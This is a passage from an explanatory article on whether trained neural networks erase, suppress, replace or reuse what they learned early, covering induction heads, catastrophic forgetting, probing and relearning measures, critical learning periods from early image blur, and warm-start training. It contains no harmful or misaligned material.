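# Whether and how a trained neural network can discard what it learned early

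## What it means for a network to discard something it learned

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. It turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training sets the weights gradually, so a network learns some things long before others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, reports that language models learn short repetitive phrases before longer coherent text. Later learning may build on this early material, bypass it or gradually erase it. Engineers who want a model without a particular habit or piece of knowledge need to know which of these their training does.

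Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the right ones, and gradient descent lowers it step by step. At each step an algorithm works out, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a little that way. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the move, one step is

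θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

In practice, each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so its direction is partly noise. Many training recipes add weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one at each step, so only weights that training on the task keeps restoring stay large. A language model's first and longest stage of training, on broad text, is called pretraining. Any shorter training afterwards is called fine-tuning.

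### Representations, features and circuits

As a network processes an input, its units take on numerical values. The values at one stage of the computation form a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A representation is a pattern in these values that encodes some property of the input. In the simplest case, one direction in the space stands for one property, such as "plural noun", and that direction is a feature. Some concepts do not lie along a straight line, so Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any geometric structure in the values that predicts a concept and also affects its expression in the output. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation.

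One much-studied circuit in language models, the induction circuit, continues repeated text by copying. Given "a b c a b", it predicts "c", because "c" followed "b" earlier. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. The induction circuit uses two heads in different layers. The first head copies the identity of each token into the list of the token after it, so the list at "c" records that "b" came before. The second head, at the final "b", matches "b" to that record and copies "c" into the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a single layer is not enough,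 because the positions of "c" and the last "b" share no information until the first head has acted.

The rule works for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could define an induction head by its behavior on repeated strings of random tokens. The head attends to the token that induction would predict and raises that token's probability. In language models of every size with more than one layer, these heads formed abruptly and early in training. At that point the loss curve showed a bump, and the model's ability to use earlier text improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. For small models made only of attention layers, they had direct causal evidence that the heads are responsible for most of this ability. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

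### Four outcomes

If training continues on text where copying no longer helps prediction, it may erase the circuit or suppress it. If it erases the circuit, the mark no longer appears in the network's activity, and relearning to copy takes as long as learning it did the first time. If it suppresses the circuit, both heads stay as they were, but some later weights change so that the heads' output no longer reaches the prediction. A little training on repetitive text then brings copying back.

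The other two outcomes, replacement and reuse, can occur while copying, or something built on it, is still useful. The circuit has been replaced if another mechanism takes over its job, whether or not the old heads still work. It has been reused if later learning makes the old heads working parts of something new. As an example of replacement, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists. Their example of reuse is that some induction heads turn into "function vector" heads during training, which pass along a compact description of the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate.

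Behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. A network fails to copy whether its copying circuit was erased or suppressed. If the circuit was replaced, the network copies just as well as one whose circuit never changed.

Catastrophic forgetting is the standard example of why it is hard to tell whether a network has discarded something it learned. When a network is trained on one task and then on another, its performance on the first can collapse, as McCloskey and Cohen described in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) lists reports of this in image classifiers, systems that learn by trial and error, and large language models. It also notes that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, can restore abilities that seemed lost.

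In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on some of the categories in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then on others. In one network design, accuracy on the first categories fell from 87% to 48%. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal activity on the old images, without changing the network, and it scored 80%. In two other designs, accuracy fell to 59%, from 77% in one and 80% in the other, and the linear classifier scored 76% and 79%. The damage was worst in the last layers, and the linear classifier made up for it by drawing more on the earlier ones.

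### What each test can miss

The linear classifier in that experiment is a linear probe, the usual tool for reading a property from a network's activity. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) measures forgetting in the representation by fitting one probe for the old task before the new training and another after it, then taking the drop in accuracy. A probe can be much more accurate than the network's own output. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares procedures for unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. Four of them reduced a classifier's accuracy on the unwanted category to zero or almost zero, but probes still recognised that category 70% to 83% of the time.

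A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found this in *What shapes feature representations?* while studying whether training makes a network sensitive to a property by strengthening that property or by weakening the others. They made artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, trained two standard image classifiers to report one of the three, and fitted probes for all three. Probes identified every property well above chance even in the untrained networks, whose weights were still random. Each image in a second set showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on one untrained network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

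Training did both things at once. The property that the task required became easier to read, unless probes already read it perfectly. The others became harder to read than in the untrained network, though they stayed above chance. (Hermann and Lampinen call this second effect suppression, but they mean a partial loss from the activity itself, which is closer to partial erasure in the sense used here.)

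A probe score means little without a baseline, and *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) uses this point to challenge the usual account of catastrophic forgetting. Suppose training on a task raises the probe's accuracy from 60% to 75% and the output's from 10% to 75%, and later training lowers them to 61% and 14%. The probe has lost 14 points and the output 61, but each has lost more than nine tenths of what it gained. As a share of the gain, representations in the paper's experiments mostly forgot about as much as outputs. The exception was the earliest tasks, where the probe's accuracy stopped falling while the output's continued to fall. By this standard, the 80% that Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu recovered counts as retained learning only to the extent that it exceeds what a probe would get from a network that never saw the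 old categories.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers turn to ablation: they replace a component's output with a fixed or average value and see how much of the behaviour disappears. Barez and colleagues express the result as a score,

necessity = 1 − (performance with the component disabled) / (performance of the intact network)

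When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small models, the models lost much of their ability to use earlier text. A small drop is harder to interpret because other components may take over, which researchers call the hydra effect. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy token by token and found that models then paraphrased passages they would otherwise have repeated word for word. A second set of heads, which copies whole words as units of meaning, had been working in parallel. Disabling components, or ablation, also fails to detect a suppressed circuit, because removing a circuit that has no influence changes nothing.

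Researchers can instead compare the weights before and after, usually by the distance between them. Distance is a poor guide to function, because swapping two units along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared networks after matching up their units, and measured the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

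Relearning speed comes closest to the definition of erasure. Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the idea in 1885 for human memory: material that a person can no longer recall may still take less time to learn again. For networks,

savings = 1 − (steps to regain) / (steps for a network never taught)

If a network that never saw French needs 1,000 training steps to reach some score in French, and one that learned French and then lost it needs 200, the savings are 1 − 200/1,000 = 0.8. If the second network's French had been erased, we would expect savings of zero. Savings can also be negative. A network that needs 1,200 steps has savings of −0.2, which means its earlier training slows its relearning.

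A model may, however, regain a fact quickly only because the names and the form of the question are familiar, so the comparison network needs the same familiarity. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for this using a language model of 1.5 billion parameters and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of "Myrorak" is "zoridium". Under one history the model learned the fact, under another it saw the same name and answer equally often but never together, and under a third it learned a wrong answer to the same question. All the models then trained on an identical stream of new facts. Models that had once learned a fact regained it faster than the matched controls in all three runs, while the wrong-answer history gave no detectable advantage.

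The effect was modest, at about 0.7 of a step, or some 18% of the roughly four steps needed for a wholly new fact. This percentage is stricter than the simple formula because it compares the difference between the taught and matched models with the number of steps needed for a new fact. Forgetting was also incomplete at the time of the test, as the taught models still slightly favoured the right answer. The effect remained after Zhou adjusted for this statistically.

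### When suppression turns into erasure

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used behaviour, probes, weight distance and relearning to test whether one small transformer had discarded rules it had learned. The result depended on when they measured. They pretrained the network on strings from an artificial grammar with four levels, in which every symbol can expand in six equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned it on strings that used only three of the six, so the other three were deleted from the training data. The deleted rules' share of the network's output soon fell from a half to nearly nothing. Yet when a deleted expansion appeared in the context, the internal activity was almost the same as for a permitted synonym, and the network still used the expansion to predict what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of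 magnitude more steps. The deleted rules were therefore suppressed for most of the experiment, but by the end the probes could no longer read them properly.

The loss of behaviour and the loss of the representation had different causes. Luo and colleagues trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent in which each step is about as long as the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. A weight pushed steadily in one direction moves about ηt in t steps, but if the pushes are random and partly cancel, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under steady pushes and 1/η² under random ones. Across three learning rates, the number of steps taken to lose the behaviour was proportional to 1/η, while the number taken to lose the representation was proportional to 1/η². Late in training, the distance of the weights from their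 pretrained values also followed the 1/η² rule.

The fine-tuning data trained the network to stop producing the deleted rules, but did not train it to lose its representation of them. That representation was lost gradually through accumulated noise. Strong enough weight decay sped up this loss, while pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented it. Neither changed how fast the behaviour disappeared.

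Relearning gave a less clear result, and it was tested in only one run. In the long interval between the two losses, the network regained the rules of the upper three levels faster than a fresh network learned them. At the latest checkpoint, only the top level kept any advantage. But relearning began to slow while probes could still recover the deleted rules almost perfectly, because continued fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable and retraining had to undo that too. A fresh network learns the bottom level's rules in very few steps, and at every stage the fine-tuned network took longer than that to regain them. Slow relearning is therefore weaker evidence that a network has erased a rule than fast relearning is that it has kept one.

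A transformer pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone went through the same sequence over a shorter period. It stopped producing French well before step 100. Renewed training on French restored the language immediately if it began before about step 100, but recovery was much harder after that.

### Path dependence

What a network learns first can also keep it from learning other things. Hermann and Lampinen found that when two properties of an image predicted the label equally well, networks mainly represented the one that was easier to decode from the network before training. In a simpler network, an easy property that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time displaced a harder one that did so 90% of the time.

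Researchers disagree about how strongly a finished network depends on the path its training took. Some expect strong path dependence, because early features lower the loss and so remove the gradient that would have built a different solution to the same problem. They also argue that computations with many interlocking parts may form only where earlier learning has supplied the parts. On this view, inspecting a network halfway through training would reveal a good deal about the final model, and a well-chosen early intervention could have lasting effects. Others expect most training histories to produce similar networks, because late reorganisations can remove early circuits, the data may allow only one good solution, and the parameter space has so many dimensions that training can usually find a way from a poor solution to a better one. If so, a reassuring inspection at the halfway point might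 reveal nothing about the final model.

Some of this disagreement is about what "the same place" means. Two networks can reach the same loss with different algorithms, or run the same algorithm on different internal representations. Barez and colleagues find fair support for the claim that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, and less for the claim that their representations converge. People also disagree about which training histories count. Nearly every random start might lead to one solution, while a deliberate nudge in the first hundred steps leads to another. Some would call that training process path dependent, and others would not, because ordinary runs practically never reach the second solution.

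The evidence is mixed on how much the path of training affects the final network. Induction heads form at a similar early stage in models of very different sizes, which suggests that the data and the architecture determine the outcome. But Kwok and colleagues found that during a brief initial phase, even extremely small disturbances sent otherwise identical training runs towards different solutions, an effect that faded quickly as training went on. There are also critical periods, early stretches of training in which a temporary fault in the data does lasting harm. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the field has no standard way to measure how much the path matters, which makes such findings hard to compare.

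*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) offers one measure of how much a trained network still depends on its starting point. The researchers trained the same image classifier from random starting weights of different sizes and compared the finished networks. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, every network fitted its training data almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85% down to about 59%, depending on the size of the starting weights. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this spread almost unchanged. The spread shrank to about four percentage points with Adam, and vanished with a well-tuned standard recipe that included a higher learning rate and weight decay. How much the starting weights mattered in these experiments therefore depended on the training recipe, so no single answer would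 hold for neural networks in general. However, the size of the starting weights is not something a network has learned, and two networks with equal accuracy can still work differently inside.

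## Blurred images first: an early deficit in image classifiers

The best-known evidence that early training can have a lasting effect on a network comes from an experiment modelled on childhood cataracts. If surgeons remove a child's cataract late, the child may never see sharply with that eye, even though the eye itself now works. Biologists usually attribute such critical periods to chemical changes that make the brain less able to form new connections as it ages. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested whether artificial networks, which have no such chemistry, also have critical periods.

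### An artificial cataract

The researchers trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels square. For the first t₀ epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They then trained every network, including the control with no blurred epochs (t₀ = 0), on the original images for 160 epochs, so the blurred epochs added to the training on clear images and did not replace any of it.

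If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network was much less accurate, with up to three times the control's error. The damage grew smoothly with how long the blur lasted. To find out when the network was most vulnerable, the researchers also blurred the images for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage peaked at around epoch 30, in the middle of the stretch when a normal network's accuracy climbs fastest. Once accuracy had levelled off, 40 epochs of blur did little or no damage. Kittens with one eye closed for 10 to 12 days at different ages show a similar curve.

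Achille and colleagues also found the effect in a network of a quite different design trained on handwritten digits, and when training used Adam instead of plain gradient descent. The critical period was even sharper in a ResNet, whose shortcut connections carry the gradient easily back to the early layers. That counts against the suspicion that the early layers received too weak a gradient to learn from, and direct measurement showed no weakening either. The effect was larger in deeper networks, and stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharp. The researchers suggest that weight decay slows training and also limits how far the later layers can compensate for the blur, so that the earlier ones have to learn too.

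### Which early faults do lasting harm

Networks can recover from many early faults. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down for the first part of training, or shuffled the category labels, the network soon regained its normal accuracy. An upside-down photograph still has edges, textures and fine detail, so the features that the early layers learn from it remain useful when the image is turned back. Shuffling the labels changes only the last step, which matches features to category names.

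The researchers also replaced every image with random noise, so that the network could only memorise which pattern went with which label. This did lasting harm, but less than blur did, which is surprising because a blurred photograph contains far more information about the real one. They think noise does less harm because the network learns nothing about photographs from it, whereas from blur it wrongly learns that photographs have no fine structure.

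Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on a ResNet with image faults of graded severity and found that which faults did the most harm depended on how severe they were. At the top of a standard five-point severity scale, changes to brightness or colour saturation did no harm. Gaussian blur and fog reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, while pixelation and added noise reduced it by more than two. When Pawlak extended the scale to nine, added noise became less harmful than pixelation or blur. The original result with pure noise fits this pattern, because pure noise contains no image from which the network could learn the wrong features.

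The damage also depends on which images are in the test. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) gradually removed the blur over the first fifth of training, much as a baby's sight sharpens. They kept mixing some blurred images into the later epochs. A ResNet trained this way made more errors on clean test images (6.92% against 5.24%) but far fewer on images corrupted by noise, frost and other distortions (18.78% against 25.03%). They conclude that an early deficit can be good for a network.

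Raj and colleagues' own comparisons suggest that most of the benefit comes from mixing blurred images with clean ones. In a separate set of runs, a network trained with blur in a fifth of its images throughout, and so with no early deficit, had an error of 18.02% on spoiled images, compared with 17.58% for the fading schedule and 24.60% for normal training. The evenly mixed training did slightly better than the fading schedule on clean images. After 20 epochs of blur and 180 clean ones, with no blurred images mixed in later, the error on clean images was 20.21%, which is hard to explain. Raj and colleagues attribute it to the network forgetting what it learned from the blurred images, but that should harm its performance on blurred images, and 20 epochs is well short of the threshold that Achille and colleagues found.

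### Fisher information and the layers of the network

To explain the critical period, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly a network's output depends on its weights. For an image x, a classifier with weights w gives each label y a probability p(y|x). If every weight moves a little, by amounts collected in a vector δ, these probabilities shift. For small δ, the average shift is proportional to δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix:

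F = E[∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ]

The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to the weights. The average E runs over the training images and, for each image, over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. A weight with high Fisher information is one on which the output depends, while a weight with low Fisher information can change or disappear with little effect. The full matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which is far too large to compute, so the researchers used the sum of its diagonal entries:

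tr F = E[‖∇log p(y|x)‖²]

This quantity rose steeply while accuracy was climbing, then fell even though accuracy kept improving slightly. The curve closely followed the network's vulnerability to blur, as measured with the sliding window. Achille and colleagues interpret the rise as memorisation and the fall as forgetting, in which the network discards redundant connections and unnecessary details.

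The fall in Fisher information is weak evidence of forgetting on its own, because Fisher information also drops when a network becomes more confident. For example, a classifier with one weight w and two labels might give the first label a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) for an input x. Its Fisher information for that input is x²p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25x² when the classifier is undecided to about 0.01x² when it is 99% sure, even though it has discarded nothing.

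In a network trained normally, the middle layers had the largest share of the Fisher information. With blurred images, the later layers' share grew, since blur destroys the small and medium-sized structures that the middle layers process and leaves only the overall shape. The middle layers regained much of their share if the blur ended early, but if it ended late, the shares hardly changed throughout the training on sharp images that followed. The researchers call this a loss of "information plasticity" (plasticity is the ability to learn from new data). Upside-down images did not change the shares. Noise increased the share of the earliest layers, which may be why the network recovered from it more easily.

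After normal training, many of the first layer's filters, the small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image, picked out fine detail. In a network trained on blurred images until after the critical period, the filters were all smooth, even though it had since trained on sharp images. Later training built on these smooth filters, and the sharp ones that normally form never appeared. Fisher information gave little sign of this because the deficit barely changed the first layer's share. Fisher information measures how much the output depends on a layer, which can stay the same when the layer computes something different.

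Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, so Achille and colleagues pictured the weights passing through a narrow, sharply curved region early in training, then entering a wide valley they cannot leave. A later experiment shows that the weights are not stuck at one point. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched weight decay on or off at different times. Starting it 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5% to 7%, while stopping it after about 100 of the 200 epochs made no difference. Late changes to weight decay still moved the weights a long way without changing accuracy, so the valley, if there is one, contains many solutions of similar quality. Golatkar and colleagues also warn against treating low Fisher information at the end of training as the cause of good accuracy, since its early behavior seemed to matter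 more.

### Detail that networks learn and then drop

More direct evidence of forgetting comes from reading the network's activity. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, trained a second, small network to recover a property Y from the activity Z of a chosen layer, and defined the usable information as

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − L

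H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, before looking at the activity, and L is the small network's average loss on new examples. This is a probe score in different units, except that the probe can be nonlinear.

In one experiment, researchers divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10 arbitrarily into two groups of five and trained a ResNet to name only the group. The network therefore needed only one bit of information about an image's category, enough to identify its group. Measured with a probe, the last layer still gained information about the exact category early in training, but lost it around epoch 100. By the end, the probe detected only the one bit that gives the group. The experiment did not test whether earlier layers kept the extra information or how quickly the network could have relearned it.

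The information rose but did not fall when the starting learning rate was 0.01 instead of 0.1, or when each training step used 256 or more images instead of 128. Large steps computed from small batches are noisy, so this agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that accumulated noise removed a representation their small transformer no longer needed for its task. The rise and fall also did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories in 20 natural groups.

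Networks also kept some irrelevant information. In a simpler task, a network had to identify the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard, then point left or right to the target of that colour. A small network trained from random weights ended with almost no colour information in its last layer, where only the direction is needed. Kleinman and colleagues then trained networks to name the colour for the first 20 epochs before giving them the full task. These networks kept some of the colour information to the end of training, and the longer the first stage lasted, the worse they did on new examples.

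But early training on a different task can also help. On CIFAR-100, training a network to name all 100 categories for the first 20 epochs raised its final accuracy on the 20 broader groups from 83.5% to 85.6%. Unlike blur, the first task directed the network towards more detail than the second task needed.

### Two pathways that share one task

None of this explains why a network given sharp images should fail to learn from them. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) offers a possible reason, using a model simple enough to solve on paper. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies and adds, so the whole network can compute only what a single layer could, but its depth still affects how it learns. The model has two separate pathways, like two eyes, whose outputs are added together. Freezing the weights of one pathway for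 a while is the equivalent of covering one eye.

Suppose the network must pass on one property of its input with strength s. Pathway A passes it on with strength a and pathway B with strength b, so the remaining error is e = s − a − b and the loss is e²/2. If each pathway has two layers, a is the product of two weights, a = w₁w₂. Gradient descent in very small steps changes each weight at a rate equal to the other weight times the error:

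dw₁/dt = w₂e and dw₂/dt = w₁e

By the product rule, a grows at the rate (w₁² + w₂²)e. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so each squared weight is just a. The same holds for B, and therefore

da/dt = 2a(s − a − b)

db/dt = 2b(s − a − b)

Each pathway grows at a rate proportional to its own strength times an error that both share. Both therefore grow at the same percentage rate at any moment, so the ratio a/b stays fixed as long as both are open.

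Let s = 1 and let both pathways start at 0.001. If both are open throughout, they stay equal and each ends at 0.5. Suppose instead that B is closed until A reaches 0.99. When B opens, the ratio of A to B is 990 to 1 and the error is only 0.009. The two then grow together, keeping that ratio, until they add up to 1, so B ends at 1/991, or about 0.00101. B can now be trained as freely as A, but it grows by less than 1% because gradient descent changes weights only to reduce an error, and almost no error remains to drive a reorganisation.

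The equations in the paper give the same result. For a pathway of D layers, Kleinman and colleagues write p for the weight in the last layer and q for the weight in each of the others. Leaving out a constant that sets the speed,

dq/dt = q^(D−2) p e and dp/dt = q^(D−1) e

With D = 2 these become dq/dt = pe and dp/dt = qe, the pair used above. In the paper, the total strength of a single pathway with equal weights grows at the rate D·a^(2−2/D)·(s − a), which for two layers is 2a(s − a). With two pathways, the error s − a becomes s − a − b. A closed pathway in the paper keeps contributing its frozen output, as B does in the example.

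The fixed ratio depends on equal starting weights. The researchers' main simulations started with unequal weights (q² − p² = 1), in which case a weak pathway can grow faster than in proportion to its strength. But in the example above this would only raise B's final strength from about 0.001 to about 0.004, so the lack of remaining error matters more than the ratio.

A small head start matters more in a deeper network. If B opens as soon as A has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, then with two layers the 2 to 1 ratio persists and B ends at a third. With three layers, growth is proportional to strength raised to the power 4/3, so the stronger pathway also grows by a larger percentage, and B ends at about 0.03. Achille and colleagues likewise found that early blur harms deeper classifiers more.

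Real data have many properties, and the model learns those with the largest s first. Closing B in the middle of training therefore affected only the properties that the network had not yet learned, and closing it late affected none. B could still learn after being closed, as Kleinman and colleagues showed in one simulation. They closed B at the start and permanently removed A's ability to carry one property. When B opened, it learned that property and no other. In 1972 the anatomist Ray Guillery had found the same in young animals with one eye closed and a small injury to the other. The closed eye later took over only the region that the injured eye could not serve.

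### From an idle pathway to lost accuracy

The two-pathway model does not reproduce the main result with blurred images. It loses no accuracy, because A and B always end up summing to s, whichever contributes more. To study an early task that harms performance on a later one, Kleinman and colleagues used a different problem, filling in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table of numbers. Each table was built from a few underlying patterns, which makes the missing entries predictable. They trained a three-layer linear network first on a table made of ten patterns and then on one made of five.

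With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible, a long first stage left the network with too many patterns, and it filled in the missing entries of the second table badly. It did well if the tables changed before it had learned many of the first ten patterns. With 4,000 entries visible, the length of the first stage made no difference, and the network always ended with exactly five patterns. When few entries are visible, the network can match them in many ways, including by adapting the old solution. When more are visible, the old solution still leaves an error, which training removes.

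The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with an earlier paper by the same three researchers. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), they reported that deep linear networks eventually discard a poor early solution, while ordinary nonlinear networks do not. In that linear network, only one setting of the overall strengths fitted the data perfectly, so any other left an error, whereas in the two-pathway model every split between A and B fits equally well.

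For the nonlinear case, Kleinman and colleagues divided a ResNet's early layers into two pathways, gave each of them half of every image, and blurred one half at the start of training. They then measured whether each unit in the last layer before the output responded to changes in one half or in both. When the blur lasted long enough, the units responded only to the half that had been sharp from the start, even after 180 further epochs of normal training. Unlike in the linear model, test accuracy fell too. The damage was much smaller when the network also had to reconstruct one half from the other. They think this extra task reduces the competition between pathways. It also leaves an error that the favoured pathway cannot remove alone.

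It is uncertain how far this explains the original blur experiment. A classifier moved from blurred to sharp photographs makes errors it could learn from, but it may remove them by slightly adjusting its later layers, or by memorising individual images, before its early layers have changed much. The smooth filters and the frozen importance of the layers are consistent with this, but nobody has derived them from the model. A preliminary nonlinear model suggests that a second mechanism may also contribute. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *A Minimal and Flexible Model for Investigating Critical Learning Periods*, trained a small network on a slightly wrong target before the right one. Learning then slowed at a plateau while the error was still large. In another version, they froze some units early in training. If the freeze lasted too long, these units never became active unless the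 training labels were noisy enough.

### Whether the damage is permanent

Achille and colleagues describe the damage as permanent, regardless of further training. In their main experiment, every network trained for the same number of clean epochs, but the learning rate fell by 3% after every epoch, including the blurred ones. It was at 16% of its starting value by epoch 60 and below 5% by epoch 100. A network with a long blurred start therefore began training on sharp images when its steps were too small to move its weights far.

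Pawlak tested whether this mattered. He repeated the ResNet version of the original experiment with heavy pixelation instead of blur, and it reproduced the loss of accuracy. Resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the images became sharp nearly closed the gap with a network trained on sharp images from the start. The same reset closed the gap completely for warm starts, where the early deficit is a shortage of images. Higher restart rates gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs made the result worse, because the rate would still have been well above that on the normal schedule.

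Achille and colleagues tested whether the falling learning rate might be responsible by repeating their experiment at a constant rate. They still found a critical period, though a longer one. But the constant rate was 0.001, so the network took small steps throughout training. Their main runs began at a rate 50 times higher, and the falling schedule would have taken almost 130 epochs to get that low.

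The two results are therefore compatible. The constant-rate experiment shows that a critical period does not require the learning rate to fall during training, but not that a network would fail to recover at a high rate. After Pawlak's reset, the network recovered most of the accuracy it had lost in the standard experiment, so early training had not destroyed its ability to learn from sharp images. This does not show that early blur is harmless, because a small gap remained. The deficit is also still permanent if the network keeps taking small steps, as it does under most training schedules, which lower the learning rate and never raise it again.

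The two-pathway model cannot explain the recovery. In its equations, the learning rate sets only how fast the strengths change, so a higher rate would bring B to the same 0.001 sooner. The equations leave out the finite length and randomness of real training steps. Large, noisy steps can move a network away from a solution that already fits its training data, which creates new error to learn from. In *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (2021), a tenfold higher learning rate in a second stage of training removed much of the disadvantage left by the first. The paper also points to noise, suggesting that early training had reduced it in the later steps.

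Resetting the learning rate may also fall short because the weights have grown in the meantime. In many modern networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number leaves the output unchanged, so the effect of a step depends on its length relative to the length of the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this the effective learning rate. For plain gradient descent it is η/‖θ‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weights, so if the weights have doubled in length, restoring η brings back only a quarter of the original effect. In their warm-start experiment, raising the learning rate changed the network's internal activity much more if they also kept the weights from growing. Weight growth could explain the small gap in Pawlak's experiment, though Pawlak did not measure the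 weights.

Pawlak also reported only accuracy, so we don't know what happened to the early features after the reset. High accuracy on sharp images suggests that the network learned features for fine detail. These may have replaced the smooth filters or formed alongside them, and only inspecting the filters or using a probe could show which happened. Testing how the network relearns blurred images would show whether any of the early training remained.

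In a further experiment, Pawlak degraded the early images of only some categories. The trained networks confused those categories with the ones whose images had always been clean, but did not show the same confusion among the clean categories. Pawlak reports that changing the learning rate helps less in this case. Overall accuracy can remain high, so the damage is easy to miss unless errors are counted for each category.

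## Training on half the data first: warm starts

Early data can do lasting harm even when nothing is wrong with them except that there are too few. A company that collects new data every day would like to update yesterday's model instead of training a new one, which practitioners call a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that this saves time but produces a less accurate model. They trained classifiers to convergence on a random half of the training images, then continued on all of them. For comparison, they trained the same networks on all the images from random weights. On new images from CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

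| Network and optimiser | All images from the start | Half, then all | Half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% | 41.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% | 70.5% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% | 31.8% |

The accuracies are low by current standards, partly because Ash and Adams used a small, fixed learning rate and did not add altered copies of the images. The warm-started ResNets fitted their training images as well as the others, so their accuracy was lower only on new images. The three-layer network gained almost nothing from the second half of the data. Logistic regression, which has one layer and a loss function with only one minimum, lost very little accuracy. With Adam, a warm-started ResNet lost more than six percentage points on CIFAR-100 but almost nothing on photographs of house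 numbers, which are easier to classify.

The larger the first portion of the data, the smaller the gap. The harm therefore comes from the first portion being incomplete, not simply from having trained before. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* found that, with Adam, five to ten epochs on half the images were enough to cause the harm, before the network had fitted that half. Adding the data in more stages made the final accuracy worse, and wider or deeper networks still had a gap.

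Moving gradually from half the data to the full set did not remove the gap either. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that gradual change makes the loss of plasticity less of a problem. But it studies changing tasks, whereas in a warm start the task stays the same and only the number of examples grows.

### Warm starts that match a fresh network

Ash and Adams tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes in both rounds of training. Some warm-started ResNets did as well as networks trained from scratch, but they took about as long to train, even without counting the first round. Their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first round, and networks with a higher correlation tended to be less accurate. Ash and Adams concluded that the successful networks had forgotten what they learned from the first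 half.

This looks like erasure. The correlation is weak evidence, for the same reason that distance between weights is. The training times are better evidence because they come close to measuring relearning savings, and by that measure the savings are near zero. They aren't conclusive, though, because they cover the whole task, and nobody probed for the particular features learned in the first round.

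Raising the learning rate is one way to reach such solutions, and Pawlak's reset reached them after early pixelation. Lyle and colleagues trained networks for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 on all of it. When they raised the learning rate again for the second stage and kept the weights from growing, all three groups ended with the same accuracy.

### Shrink and perturb

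Ash and Adams also found a way to get the accuracy of a fresh network while keeping some of the time saved. Before each new round of training, they multiply every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1, then add a little random noise p:

θ ← λθ + p

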